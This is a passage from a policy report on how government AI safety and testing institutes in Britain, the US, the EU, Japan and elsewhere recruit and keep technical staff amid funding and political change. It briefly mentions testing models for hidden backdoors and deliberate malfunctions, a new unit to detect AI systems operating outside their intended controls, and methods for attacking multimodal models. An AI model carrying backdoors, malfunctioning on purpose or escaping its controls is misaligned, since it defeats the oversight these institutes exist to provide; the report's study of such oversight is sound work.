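A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy the company. AISI's two-year appointments make this more serious, because many of its staff will spend much of their time there thinking about their next job. People who leave also take with them knowledge of how the institute gets past safeguards and which problems it tends to miss, and they may have seen competitors' unreleased models.

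The prospect of a laboratory job can also encourage rigorous testing, because a laboratory hiring someone to find flaws in its models would probably be impressed by a tester who had found serious ones. According to The New York Times, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is only weak evidence that its staff are not lenient, because outsiders cannot see what the testers chose not to pursue. The loss of knowledge seems a more certain harm than leniency, since it does not depend on anyone behaving badly.

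A ban would also have a major drawback. Someone who worked at AISI for two years and then had to stay away from laboratories for another two would spend four years outside the companies that train the most capable models, in a field where skills go out of date quickly. They would be risking their career as well as accepting lower pay. In September 2026 the FTC dropped a milder rule, which required former staff to get clearance before taking part in certain matters, partly because it said the rule had "chilled" its hiring of economists and technologists. The FTC gave no figures and also considered the rule redundant, so this evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

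A ban would probably not end recruitment. Geoffrey Irving left AISI to start a non-profit and Yarin Gal is at Oxford, and people with similar plans might have joined despite a ban. Engineers in the middle of a laboratory career would be the most likely to refuse, and they are already the hardest to recruit.

A short, paid waiting period would be cheaper. Suppose that 50 of AISI's technical staff left each year, half of them for laboratories, and that AISI paid each of those 25 for six months at its top salary of £145,000 a year. This would cost about £1.8 million a year, or less than 3% of its £66 million budget. Each leaver would still lose at least £57,500, plus any shares, because six months' pay at Anthropic's lowest advertised London salary for alignment research is £130,000. That loss might deter some applicants, but far fewer than a two-year ban would.

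A six-month wait would also make knowledge of particular tests less valuable, because models and methods change quickly. It would do less to stop staff from being lenient towards a laboratory they hoped to join, since the job would still be available afterwards. To reduce that risk, an institute could require staff to report job talks with a laboratory and stop testing its models as soon as the talks began. An international inspectorate would have reason to be stricter, because its findings could lead to penalties. Its rules might also be harder to enforce, since its former staff would live in many countries, some of which would want the laboratories to hire them.

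## Keeping the institution working through political change

Andy Burnham became Britain's Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. Two days later he abolished AISI's parent department, but AISI continued in a new one, and in October the government promised it another £120 million. News also broke on 20 July that CAISI's director had resigned after three months in the job. In November CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its evaluations.

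Both institutes began in November 2023, one under Rishi Sunak and the other under Joe Biden. Both leaders were out of office by the end of January 2025, and each institute then had to keep its staff under a government that had not created it.

### The threat to dismiss new staff

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that this did not close CAISI, but the centre was already short of leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, and NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year.

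On 19 February Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 employees who were still on probation. Probation usually lasts for the first year of a federal job, and employees have few rights of appeal during it. NIST would have lost about 15% of its roughly 3,400 employees. CAISI would have lost most of its staff, because it was so new that most of them were still on probation.

The plan does not seem to have singled out AI safety. The administration was dismissing probationary staff across the federal government, and NIST's programme to subsidise chip manufacturing also stood to lose more than half its people. Dismissing probationary staff is much worse for a new team than for an old one, because more of the new team are recent hires. If a team starts from nothing and hires at a steady rate, everyone is in their first year of service after one year, half are after two and a third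 after three. CAISI was 15 months old in February 2025, and its first director had arrived a year before. Steady hiring over 12 to 15 months would put between 80% and 100% of the staff in their first year.

Axios described CAISI as "gutted" before the dismissals had happened, which proved premature. CAISI had a new name by June, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September, and was recruiting again the following February. There appears to be no public count of how many staff NIST dismissed or how many left beforehand. CAISI probably kept most of its technical staff, because it would have struggled to replace a whole team in a few months with a flat budget and slow federal hiring.

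Several outsiders had argued against the cuts. Frazier (2025) warned in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the cuts would weaken the government's AI expertise and probably delay Trump's own goals for AI. At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and the Senate confirmed him as Commerce Secretary on the day the reports appeared. The outside criticism or Lutnick's regard for NIST might have helped CAISI, but nobody involved has explained publicly why it survived.

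A threat can do damage even if nobody carries it out, because the staff with the best outside offers can leave most easily. At CAISI, these were probably the people laboratories most wanted to hire.

CAISI's recruits are still at risk of losing their jobs when their one-year trial period ends, because an official who wanted a smaller centre could approve fewer of them to stay.

AISI's two-year appointments by exception create a similar weakness. If their start dates are spread evenly, half expire each year, so a minister could shrink the team quickly by not asking the Civil Service Commission for extensions. No minister has tried this, but the arrangements that let both institutes hire quickly also give technical staff less job security than career officials.

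An international inspectorate would be most vulnerable to political change in its first year or two, when almost all its staff would be new. A member state with second thoughts about the agreement might also find it easiest to press for cuts then. To protect its first recruits, the inspectorate could give them longer contracts or set end dates that don't depend on its budget cycle. A treaty might protect them further.

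### CAISI's change of mission

The June 2025 renaming dropped the word "safety", which an early draft had kept. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release under which the institute would also have kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work.

Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports his complaint that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But he also wanted CAISI to keep evaluating commercial AI systems and ensure they met national security standards. NIST (2025) described the centre's new role as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government.

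The work of technical staff probably changed less than the organization's name. CAISI continued to test models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for offensive hacking skills and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Researchers who had joined to do that testing could still do it, but those who had joined because the government said it cared about safety might have felt differently.

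### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 CAISI came close to having a director straight from a frontier laboratory: Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. There are two accounts of what happened.

According to the Washington Post, as summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on Monday 20 April and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected.

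The Commerce Department told Mitchell that it had picked Burns, then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, the government chose Burns and then replaced him with Fall. The department's version may be literally true, since a new employee can start on Monday and still be filling in forms on Thursday. But the Post's account is more convincing, even though its sources were anonymous, because only it explains why the department changed its mind within days. The Associated Press also later wrote that the government had hired and then fired Burns.

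The dispute with Anthropic makes the Post's explanation plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a risk to the supply chain. But on 17 April, three days before Burns started, the White House described a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The administration wanted wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model that week. Evidently, some officials were willing to use the company's model but objected to having one of its former researchers in charge of testing.

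Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. Ball called Burns's removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". The next person CAISI approaches at a laboratory will have to consider whether their employer might fall out of favour before their first day.

An employer can easily reduce this risk by consulting everyone who could block an appointment before the candidate resigns. If the White House had objected a month earlier, Burns might have kept both his shares and his position at Anthropic. An inspectorate's appointments could face objections from more parties than CAISI's, since any member state might distrust people from another country's laboratories. The inspectorate could also promise severance pay to recruits whose appointments fell through for political reasons.

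Fall was a much safer choice politically. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He still left after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be so, but in April the department had announced him as CAISI's "next Director" and said he had the scientific leadership the job needed. Its published statement mentioned no time limit.

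Fall resigned after another dispute over Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks, Mitchell reported, and Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The department gave no reason for Fall's departure, which may have had nothing to do with the dispute.

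Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as CAISI's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but still had not done so sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press looked at the centre in November. Raman, a former dean of engineering, is well qualified to oversee scientists. But he also has the rest of NIST to run, so he can't spend much time persuading hesitant researchers to leave OpenAI.

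### The end of published evaluations

CAISI lost its freedom to publish while Fall was director. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber security agency to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models could do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

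A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted CAISI. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry on a tracking website and so a weaker source, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing until the government had put the order into effect. CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by then. Companies would still submit their models, but outsiders would not see most of the results.

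Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. Budd supported a role for the NSA and accepted that some risks called for secrecy. But he argued that published results helped researchers outside government and let CAISI warn businesses about Chinese models, as it had with DeepSeek's. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His letter shows that Congress's questions about the halt began before August, the date the Associated Press gave. CAISI had not resumed publication by November.

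There is a good case for withholding some results. A detailed account of how to make a model attack a network would help attackers, and AISI also restricts some of its research to certain agencies and companies. A general halt is harder to justify because it also covers results that would not help attackers, such as a comparison of two models' overall abilities.

The halt also makes recruiting harder. Researchers in this field build their reputations on published work, and someone who spends two years on unpublished evaluations has little to show their next employer. Candidates also cannot easily judge the quality of the centre's work. If evaluation moves to classified systems, new staff will need security clearance before they can do much of it.

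### The hiring halt

By 30 September 2026, NIST had marked all six CAISI teams as "not hiring at this time". Only seven months earlier, the centre was recruiting people to assess frontier models. One small route remained open through the team that studies AI systems in real-world use, which was still taking part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

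NIST did not explain the halt, but the most likely reason is money. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A flat budget pays for fewer people each year as salaries rise. Officials may also have wanted to settle the centre's future before adding staff, since it had no permanent director and had just been renamed for the second time in sixteen months.

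ABC News reported that people have also been leaving, but didn't say how many. If CAISI has 20 to 25 staff, as its budget suggests, and they stay for two years on average, it would lose 10 to 12 of them in a year without hiring. The remaining staff would have to cover seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan and train whoever was hired next.

### AISI under three prime ministers

AISI faced its first change of government when Labour won the 2024 general election and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak. Starmer's government kept the institute and, in February 2025, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

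When AISI was renamed, Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, announced a team to study the criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. Meyer described the change as a retreat from bias and disinformation, although Kyle said AISI's priorities had not changed. Either way, the people testing models for dangerous capabilities could continue their work, and a minister who later wanted to cut AISI might now have to argue with several other departments.

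The government then funded AISI for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The £2 billion covered the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. Spread evenly, AISI's share is £60 million a year, close to the £66 million it reports as its annual funding. With four years of funding, a manager can offer a researcher a two-year post without relying on the next budget.

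In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) stated that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and that access agreements were in place with the major frontier developers. DSIT published the report on 14 July 2026, and Burnham abolished the department eight days later.

Burnham had taken over after Starmer resigned, so the governing party stayed the same through this second change of prime minister. A Labour source had told the Financial Times that there was a sense DSIT was not "firing on all cylinders", according to Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*. Most of the technology sector opposed the break-up. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, argued that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and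 that DSIT had only just recovered from the last one.

AISI fared better than the rest of the department. It moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet, according to Penketh. Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, chairs a new AI Taskforce that reports directly to the Prime Minister, according to the British Society for Immunology. Dunlop was sceptical about running AI policy from the centre, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was based in the Cabinet Office. That problem matters less for AISI, which mainly tests models and does not have to make other departments buy software.

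The move may still have harmed AISI in ways outsiders cannot see yet. Its managers have had to learn a new department's finance and personnel systems, and the institute changed director within weeks of the announcement. No wave of departures has been publicly reported.

### What the £120 million covers

The government has not published the period over which AISI will receive the £120 million. HM Treasury did not give one when it announced the "additional £120 million investment" on 24 October 2026, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) did not give one on Budget day. In the same announcement, the Treasury specified "per year" for the £10 million to study how AI will change jobs, which suggests that the £120 million is a total for several years.

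If the money covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, when the current spending plans end, it would add £40 million a year and raise AISI's annual budget by about 60%, from £66 million to £106 million. At AISI's present total spending of £330,000 per employee, the extra £40 million would pay for about 120 more people, although AISI may prefer to spend much of it on computing. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year. If it were all for one year, the budget would nearly triple, and AISI would have great trouble hiring fast enough to spend it.

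Even the cautious estimates are large by American standards. The £120 million is worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or about $54 million a year over three years. That is more than five times CAISI's whole allocation.

However, AISI will have new competitors for staff inside the British government. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory. All three will need some of the same skills as AISI. They may struggle to hire if they can't match AISI's technical allowances, but some of AISI's staff may move to them if they can.

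### Why AISI did better

Tom Skinner, a former DSIT adviser, partly credited British success in AI to cross-party support. He called DSIT's record "something that both parties built", according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*. Skinner was trying to save the department at the time and was talking about all its work, but the description fits AISI, which a Conservative prime minister founded and two Labour ones have kept.

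But CAISI has cross-party support too, at least in Congress. A House committee voted unanimously for a bill to make it permanent, and both Republicans and Democrats on the committee have asked for a bigger budget. This did not stop the White House from removing Burns or ending publication. Support from legislators helps a body survive, but the executive controls its appointments and publications from day to day. In Britain the same party normally controls the legislature and the executive, so AISI has had less need of support from other parties.

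AISI grew to more than 100 technical staff while it was part of DSIT. Most of its growth came before it moved to the centre of government, which makes closeness to the head of government a less convincing explanation for that growth. AISI did have informal links, since Jade Leung was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser for about a year.

CAISI's experience shows that closeness to political leaders can also do harm. The White House's interest in the centre led to the removal of one director and the end of published evaluations. In autumn 2026 the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work.

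Other people told the Associated Press that the arrangement could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. There is some evidence of greater prominence. Johnson reported in July that the White House had made CAISI's work one of its main ways of deciding which models represented a major advance in capability. There is less evidence of extra money. Kratsios told Congress the same month that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and the President had asked for $27 million for 2027, but at the end of September the centre was not hiring. A White House that needs quick answers about dangerous models has a reason to pay for more testers, but it might equally move the testers it already has or rely on the NSA.

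Relations with the companies probably explain more. Both institutes depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, and both have had it. AISI tested Mythos in April, and the Security Minister said it was working directly with a range of companies on frontier AI (UK government, 2026). OpenAI asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But the American government was in a serious dispute with one of the main laboratories, and CAISI's choice of director became part of it. Britain has had no comparable dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models at the new biosecurity laboratory. The credits are useful but might make a government slower to criticise the companies.

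Funding seems at least as important. British ministers gave AISI four years of funding in 2025 and added to it in 2026, while CAISI has had the same $10 million each year. Each departure matters at CAISI, with its staff of 20 or 25. With more money, it could have hired enough people to absorb some departures and a few months without a director.

The most plausible explanation is therefore that successive British governments wanted what AISI does and paid for it in advance. The Trump administration also wanted frontier models tested, but it wanted more control over who tested them and who saw the results, and did not raise the budget. This explanation is based on only two countries and less than two years of the Trump administration, and AISI has not yet had to work under a prime minister who disliked its findings.

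### Putting the institutes into law

Legal status cannot explain why AISI did better, because neither institute has a founding statute. AISI was an ordinary directorate of a ministry, DSIT, and Burnham could move it within days of taking office. The Commerce Department created CAISI at Biden's direction, and a later Commerce Secretary could change its name and purpose. In principle, either government could close its institute in the same way.

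A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would change this for CAISI by establishing the centre in law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to FedScoop. The bill's sponsor, Republican representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

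The $20 million would double CAISI's present funding, but the Institute for Progress estimated that even a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately, since a law that authorises spending does not itself provide the funds.

A founding law would make CAISI much harder to abolish, which should reassure someone thinking of leaving a laboratory to join it. But it would not by itself have prevented most of what went wrong, because the administration could still have replaced Burns, stopped publication and dismissed staff on probation. To prevent those things, the law would have to give the director a fixed term with limited grounds for removal, require the centre to publish its results except for dangerous details, and let technical staff appeal against dismissal from their first day.

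Such protections make it harder to remove a bad director, or to replace staff when the skills an institute needs change. AISI has done well with few of them because successive governments have supported it. An inspectorate could not count on such support, because it would inspect some of the governments that fund it.

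## How other countries staffed their institutes

The EU's AI Office is the closest existing body to an international inspectorate. It hires from 27 countries, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies such as OpenAI, request access to their models and fine them up to 3% of global turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI and CAISI each answer to one government and have no such powers. Other countries have tried to avoid competing with the laboratories for staff. Japan has mostly borrowed people from ministries and companies, while Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France have built on universities or research agencies.

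### The EU's AI Office

The European AI Office opened in June 2024 inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It is a better guide than AISI to hiring under rules that many governments have agreed on. But the Commission already had pay scales, entrance tests and lawyers when the office opened, and a new inspectorate might have none of these.

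The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reported in May 2024 that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work the next month. This was probably a longer-term target, since the opening was less than three weeks away. A year after opening, the office had just over 100 staff, according to *The European AI Office* (data.europa.eu). By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (Transformer). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) put the total at 145 in July 2026, about 20 more than ten months earlier.

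The office may gain 38 more posts. Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed them and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the EU was expanding the office by that number.

### Contracts and pay at the AI Office

Outsiders usually join the AI Office on one of the temporary contracts below. The terms come from the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) and its vacancy notices for a legal team leader (2025) and a seconded policy specialist (2024). The contract agent's salary comes from an EU Bubble Jobs listing for a job elsewhere in the Commission on the same type of contract.

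| Contract | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Contract agent | 1 year, extendable to 6 years in total | Basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month |
| Temporary agent | 1 to 3 years, plus one extension of up to 2 years | Normally grades AD5 to AD7 |
| Seconded national expert | 1 year at first | Salary from the home employer, with or without EU allowances |

The Commission advertised the team leader's job at grades AD5 to AD12, but someone from outside the EU institutions could normally start no higher than AD7, and could get AD8 only under "very exceptional circumstances". The Commission also gave priority to existing officials and people who had passed the EU's entrance competitions, and could hire an outsider only if none of them was the best fit.

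A contract agent's basic salary is about €53,000 to €77,000 a year, or roughly £47,000 to £68,000 at 2025 exchange rates. The office therefore pays a contract agent, at most, about what AISI pays at its lowest technical level. The gap in take-home pay is smaller, because EU staff pay a fairly low EU tax on their salaries and can receive allowances for moving abroad and for their families. However, the Commission's notices mention no allowance for scarce skills. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the pay scales leave little flexibility to attract people from companies.

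### Who can apply and how long it takes

Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. The citizenship rule excludes a British engineer who lives in Paris but not a German who works at Google DeepMind in London. AISI can also hire from the pool of European AI talent, which Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, described to Transformer as very small. Pal said the most sought-after people often moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

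The Commission also wants a balance of nationalities. In the 2025 team leader notice, it encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but reserved no posts for them. Even so, Transformer found that pressure for balance had slowed hiring. Baneth thought this pressure reflected an implicit political wish rather than a fixed rule. An inspectorate's member states would probably also want a balance of nationalities, whatever its founding treaty required.

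Hiring at the European AI Office takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The office opened its first call for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still recruiting from it that December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

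The current procedure for contract agents doesn't look much faster. Candidates had to express interest by 8 September 2026 for about 40 jobs that the office hopes to fill during 2027, and also register in a separate EU recruitment database. When a job comes up, the office will pick the best matches among them and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test or an interview. A good candidate could therefore wait from four months to more than a year for a one-year contract, which few people with an offer from Anthropic would do.

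The office took longest to fill two senior posts it badly needed, lead scientific adviser and head of AI safety. Both were vacant when it opened, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported. Matthieu Delescluse was not appointed head of AI safety until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). He had two decades of experience in digital policy.

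The Commission first looked for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser inside the EU institutions, found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. Applications closed on 13 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). More than 19 months later, the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By comparison, AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind within six months of its launch.

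Pay may have been part of the difficulty. The adviser's basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI*, 2024), or about £142,000 to £158,000 a year. That is roughly two-thirds of what AISI offered its Chief Research Officer. But AISI does not seem to have filled that job quickly either, so pay was probably not the only obstacle.

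### Whether the AI Office has enough technical staff

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the EU AI Office's compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people. In July 2026 they had 72, with 34 in compliance and 38 in safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In autumn 2026, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

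The critics are right that the EU's AI Office has fewer technical staff than AISI, which has more than 100 and no law to enforce. But this is mostly because the office is short of staff overall, not because it hired mainly lawyers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Parliament that more than 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety and that most of them had technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe. The safety unit's early recruits included Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND.

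Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI suggested to Soares that forty people could still do a good deal if they concentrated on the few companies that make the most capable models. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, who are not on its staff.

Legal powers do not seem to have made up for the office's disadvantages as an employer. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. Both had already met the citizenship rule and got through the slow hiring process, so they left for other reasons, perhaps better pay, the location or the work itself. Two people are very little evidence, however, and the office has had its full powers only since August 2026. Those powers give engineers who want to investigate laboratories, rather than advise them, a better reason to choose Brussels than they had before.

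### Borrowing staff in Japan

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five related organisations. At the end of 2025 the institute had 35 staff, only 20 of them full-time, according to *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), its guide for recruits and for companies that lend it staff.

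When a company lends an employee, IPA pays the company a salary set on IPA's own scale. The employee normally works full-time at the institute and returns to the company one day a month, but a specialist can work there two or three days a week. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Japan. Lending gets around the pay gap because the employee does not have to resign or give up shares, and the company can make up any difference in salary.

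Secondment also creates conflicts of interest. The institute tells companies that their secondees can pass the latest information back to them, as long as they respect confidentiality, and that a company can still bid for any of the institute's contracts except those its secondee works on. That may be acceptable for a body that writes guidance, but it would be unacceptable for an inspectorate to have OpenAI's employees reporting back to OpenAI once a month.

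Japan's ministries also lend staff to its institute. In February 2026 the government began asking them for 13 officials, for one or two years each, according to the Cabinet Office's plan to strengthen the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026). Five would work on guidelines and certification for fields such as healthcare and robotics, and three on security. The other five would handle administration, international relations and a survey of how people use AI. None of the 13 would mainly test frontier models.

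In the plan, Japan's Cabinet Office judged that the institute lacked the people and money to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations. The institute had relied on work by national research institutes and contractors such as NEC, and had itself produced only guides. It had not checked models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions.

Japan has since moved closer to the British approach. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on 12 December that the government planned to double the institute's staff. A week later the Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for 200 staff, to match Britain. The governing party wants the institute to be able to pay more than the civil service, and the institute is now recruiting engineers, mainly researchers.

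Funding has grown faster than staff. A supplementary budget gave ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute (about £44 million at the plan's exchange rate), up from ¥380 million in the previous year's, though some of that money will pay for robot safety research at another agency. The plan calls for 60 staff in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028, half the number Takaichi asked for.

### Building on universities and research agencies

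Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in May 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. South Korea opened its institute within ETRI, a government electronics research agency, in November 2024. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies agreed to work with it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*.

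Canada also launched its institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Much of its research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a charity that funds academics. France created INESIA in early 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including its cyber security agency and the computer science institute Inria. INESIA's staffing has more in common with the Canadian institute's than with the EU's, although Japan's Cabinet Office groups France with the EU, presumably because both work through the AI Act.

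A government that builds on existing research groups can start quickly, because the researchers already have jobs, computers and colleagues. They can also publish and keep their academic careers. But the institute gets only the expertise its host already has. A university group may be very good at testing public models but know little about how a laboratory trains a new one. A multinational body using this approach would pay national research centres to do the testing. This might be cheap, but a country under inspection could object to relying on a rival's research centre.

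Australia's institute is the newest of the group. The government announced it in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, and placed it inside the industry department. AISI began in a similar way, so Australia's success in recruiting laboratory staff will probably depend on whether the department can pay them more than ordinary public servants.

### Which methods reached the laboratories

Direct hiring has the best record of recruiting from frontier laboratories, and AISI is the clearest example. The AI Office also hires directly and has recruited at least one person from Google, but its scientific adviser is an academic and its head of AI safety came from digital policy. Because the two bodies recruit in the same part of the world, the comparison suggests that direct hiring works much better with special pay, fast selection and few limits on nationality, though it can't show which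 of these matters most.

Japan's institute borrowed officials and company staff, though the companies seem to be ordinary Japanese employers rather than companies like OpenAI. Institutes built on universities and research agencies get mainly academics and government scientists, almost by definition.

Location could explain some of this. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its researchers there can join AISI without moving. Tokyo, Seoul and Brussels have far fewer frontier-laboratory researchers nearby. Still, after two years of borrowing staff, Japan's government decided it needed to hire more researchers of its own, which is fairly strong evidence against relying on secondees for technical work.

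### Exchanges of staff between institutes

Britain and the United States agreed in September 2025 that AISI and CAISI would exchange talent, in one line of a non-binding memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. A British tester on exchange would presumably have to stay on AISI's payroll, because CAISI employs only US citizens, and would need American permission to see anything classified.

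Other cooperation has mostly involved sharing methods. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 people from the two countries, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Among other work, the South Koreans presented their method for attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. Ten members of an international network of institutes also run joint tests. Workshops and joint tests spread skills without anyone changing employer, so they avoid most of the problems with pay and vetting, but they don't add to an institute's staff.

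Some people have moved between institutes by changing jobs, as Grosse-Holz did when she left AISI for Brussels. The Commission's form for seconded experts also has a box for admitting people from countries outside the EU, and ticking it would let AISI lend someone to the AI Office. The Commission left the box unticked in its 2024 notice for a policy specialist.

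## How international organisations employ experts

The EU's AI Office recruits under rules that 27 governments agreed on. An international inspectorate might have to satisfy far more governments, as two existing bodies do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 180 member states and checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both send inspectors into countries that may not want them there, which AISI has never had to do.

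States creating an inspectorate would probably copy many of its employment rules from these bodies, because diplomats already know those rules and writing new ones would take a long time. Some of the existing rules would suit AI experts better than expected.

### Pay under the UN common system

The IAEA is part of the UN common system, under which the United Nations and many related organisations share pay scales and employment rules. The OPCW uses the same grades and salary scale, although it is not a UN agency.

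Professional salaries in the UN system follow the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations. An international body must attract people from all its member states, so it has to pay enough to interest citizens of the country with the best-paid civil service. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which advises the UN General Assembly on pay, decides which country that is, currently the United States. In a 2025 comparison, ICSC found that Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands paid their officials 26% to 36% less, after adjusting for living costs. It did not compare Switzerland or Singapore, although staff representatives wanted it to.

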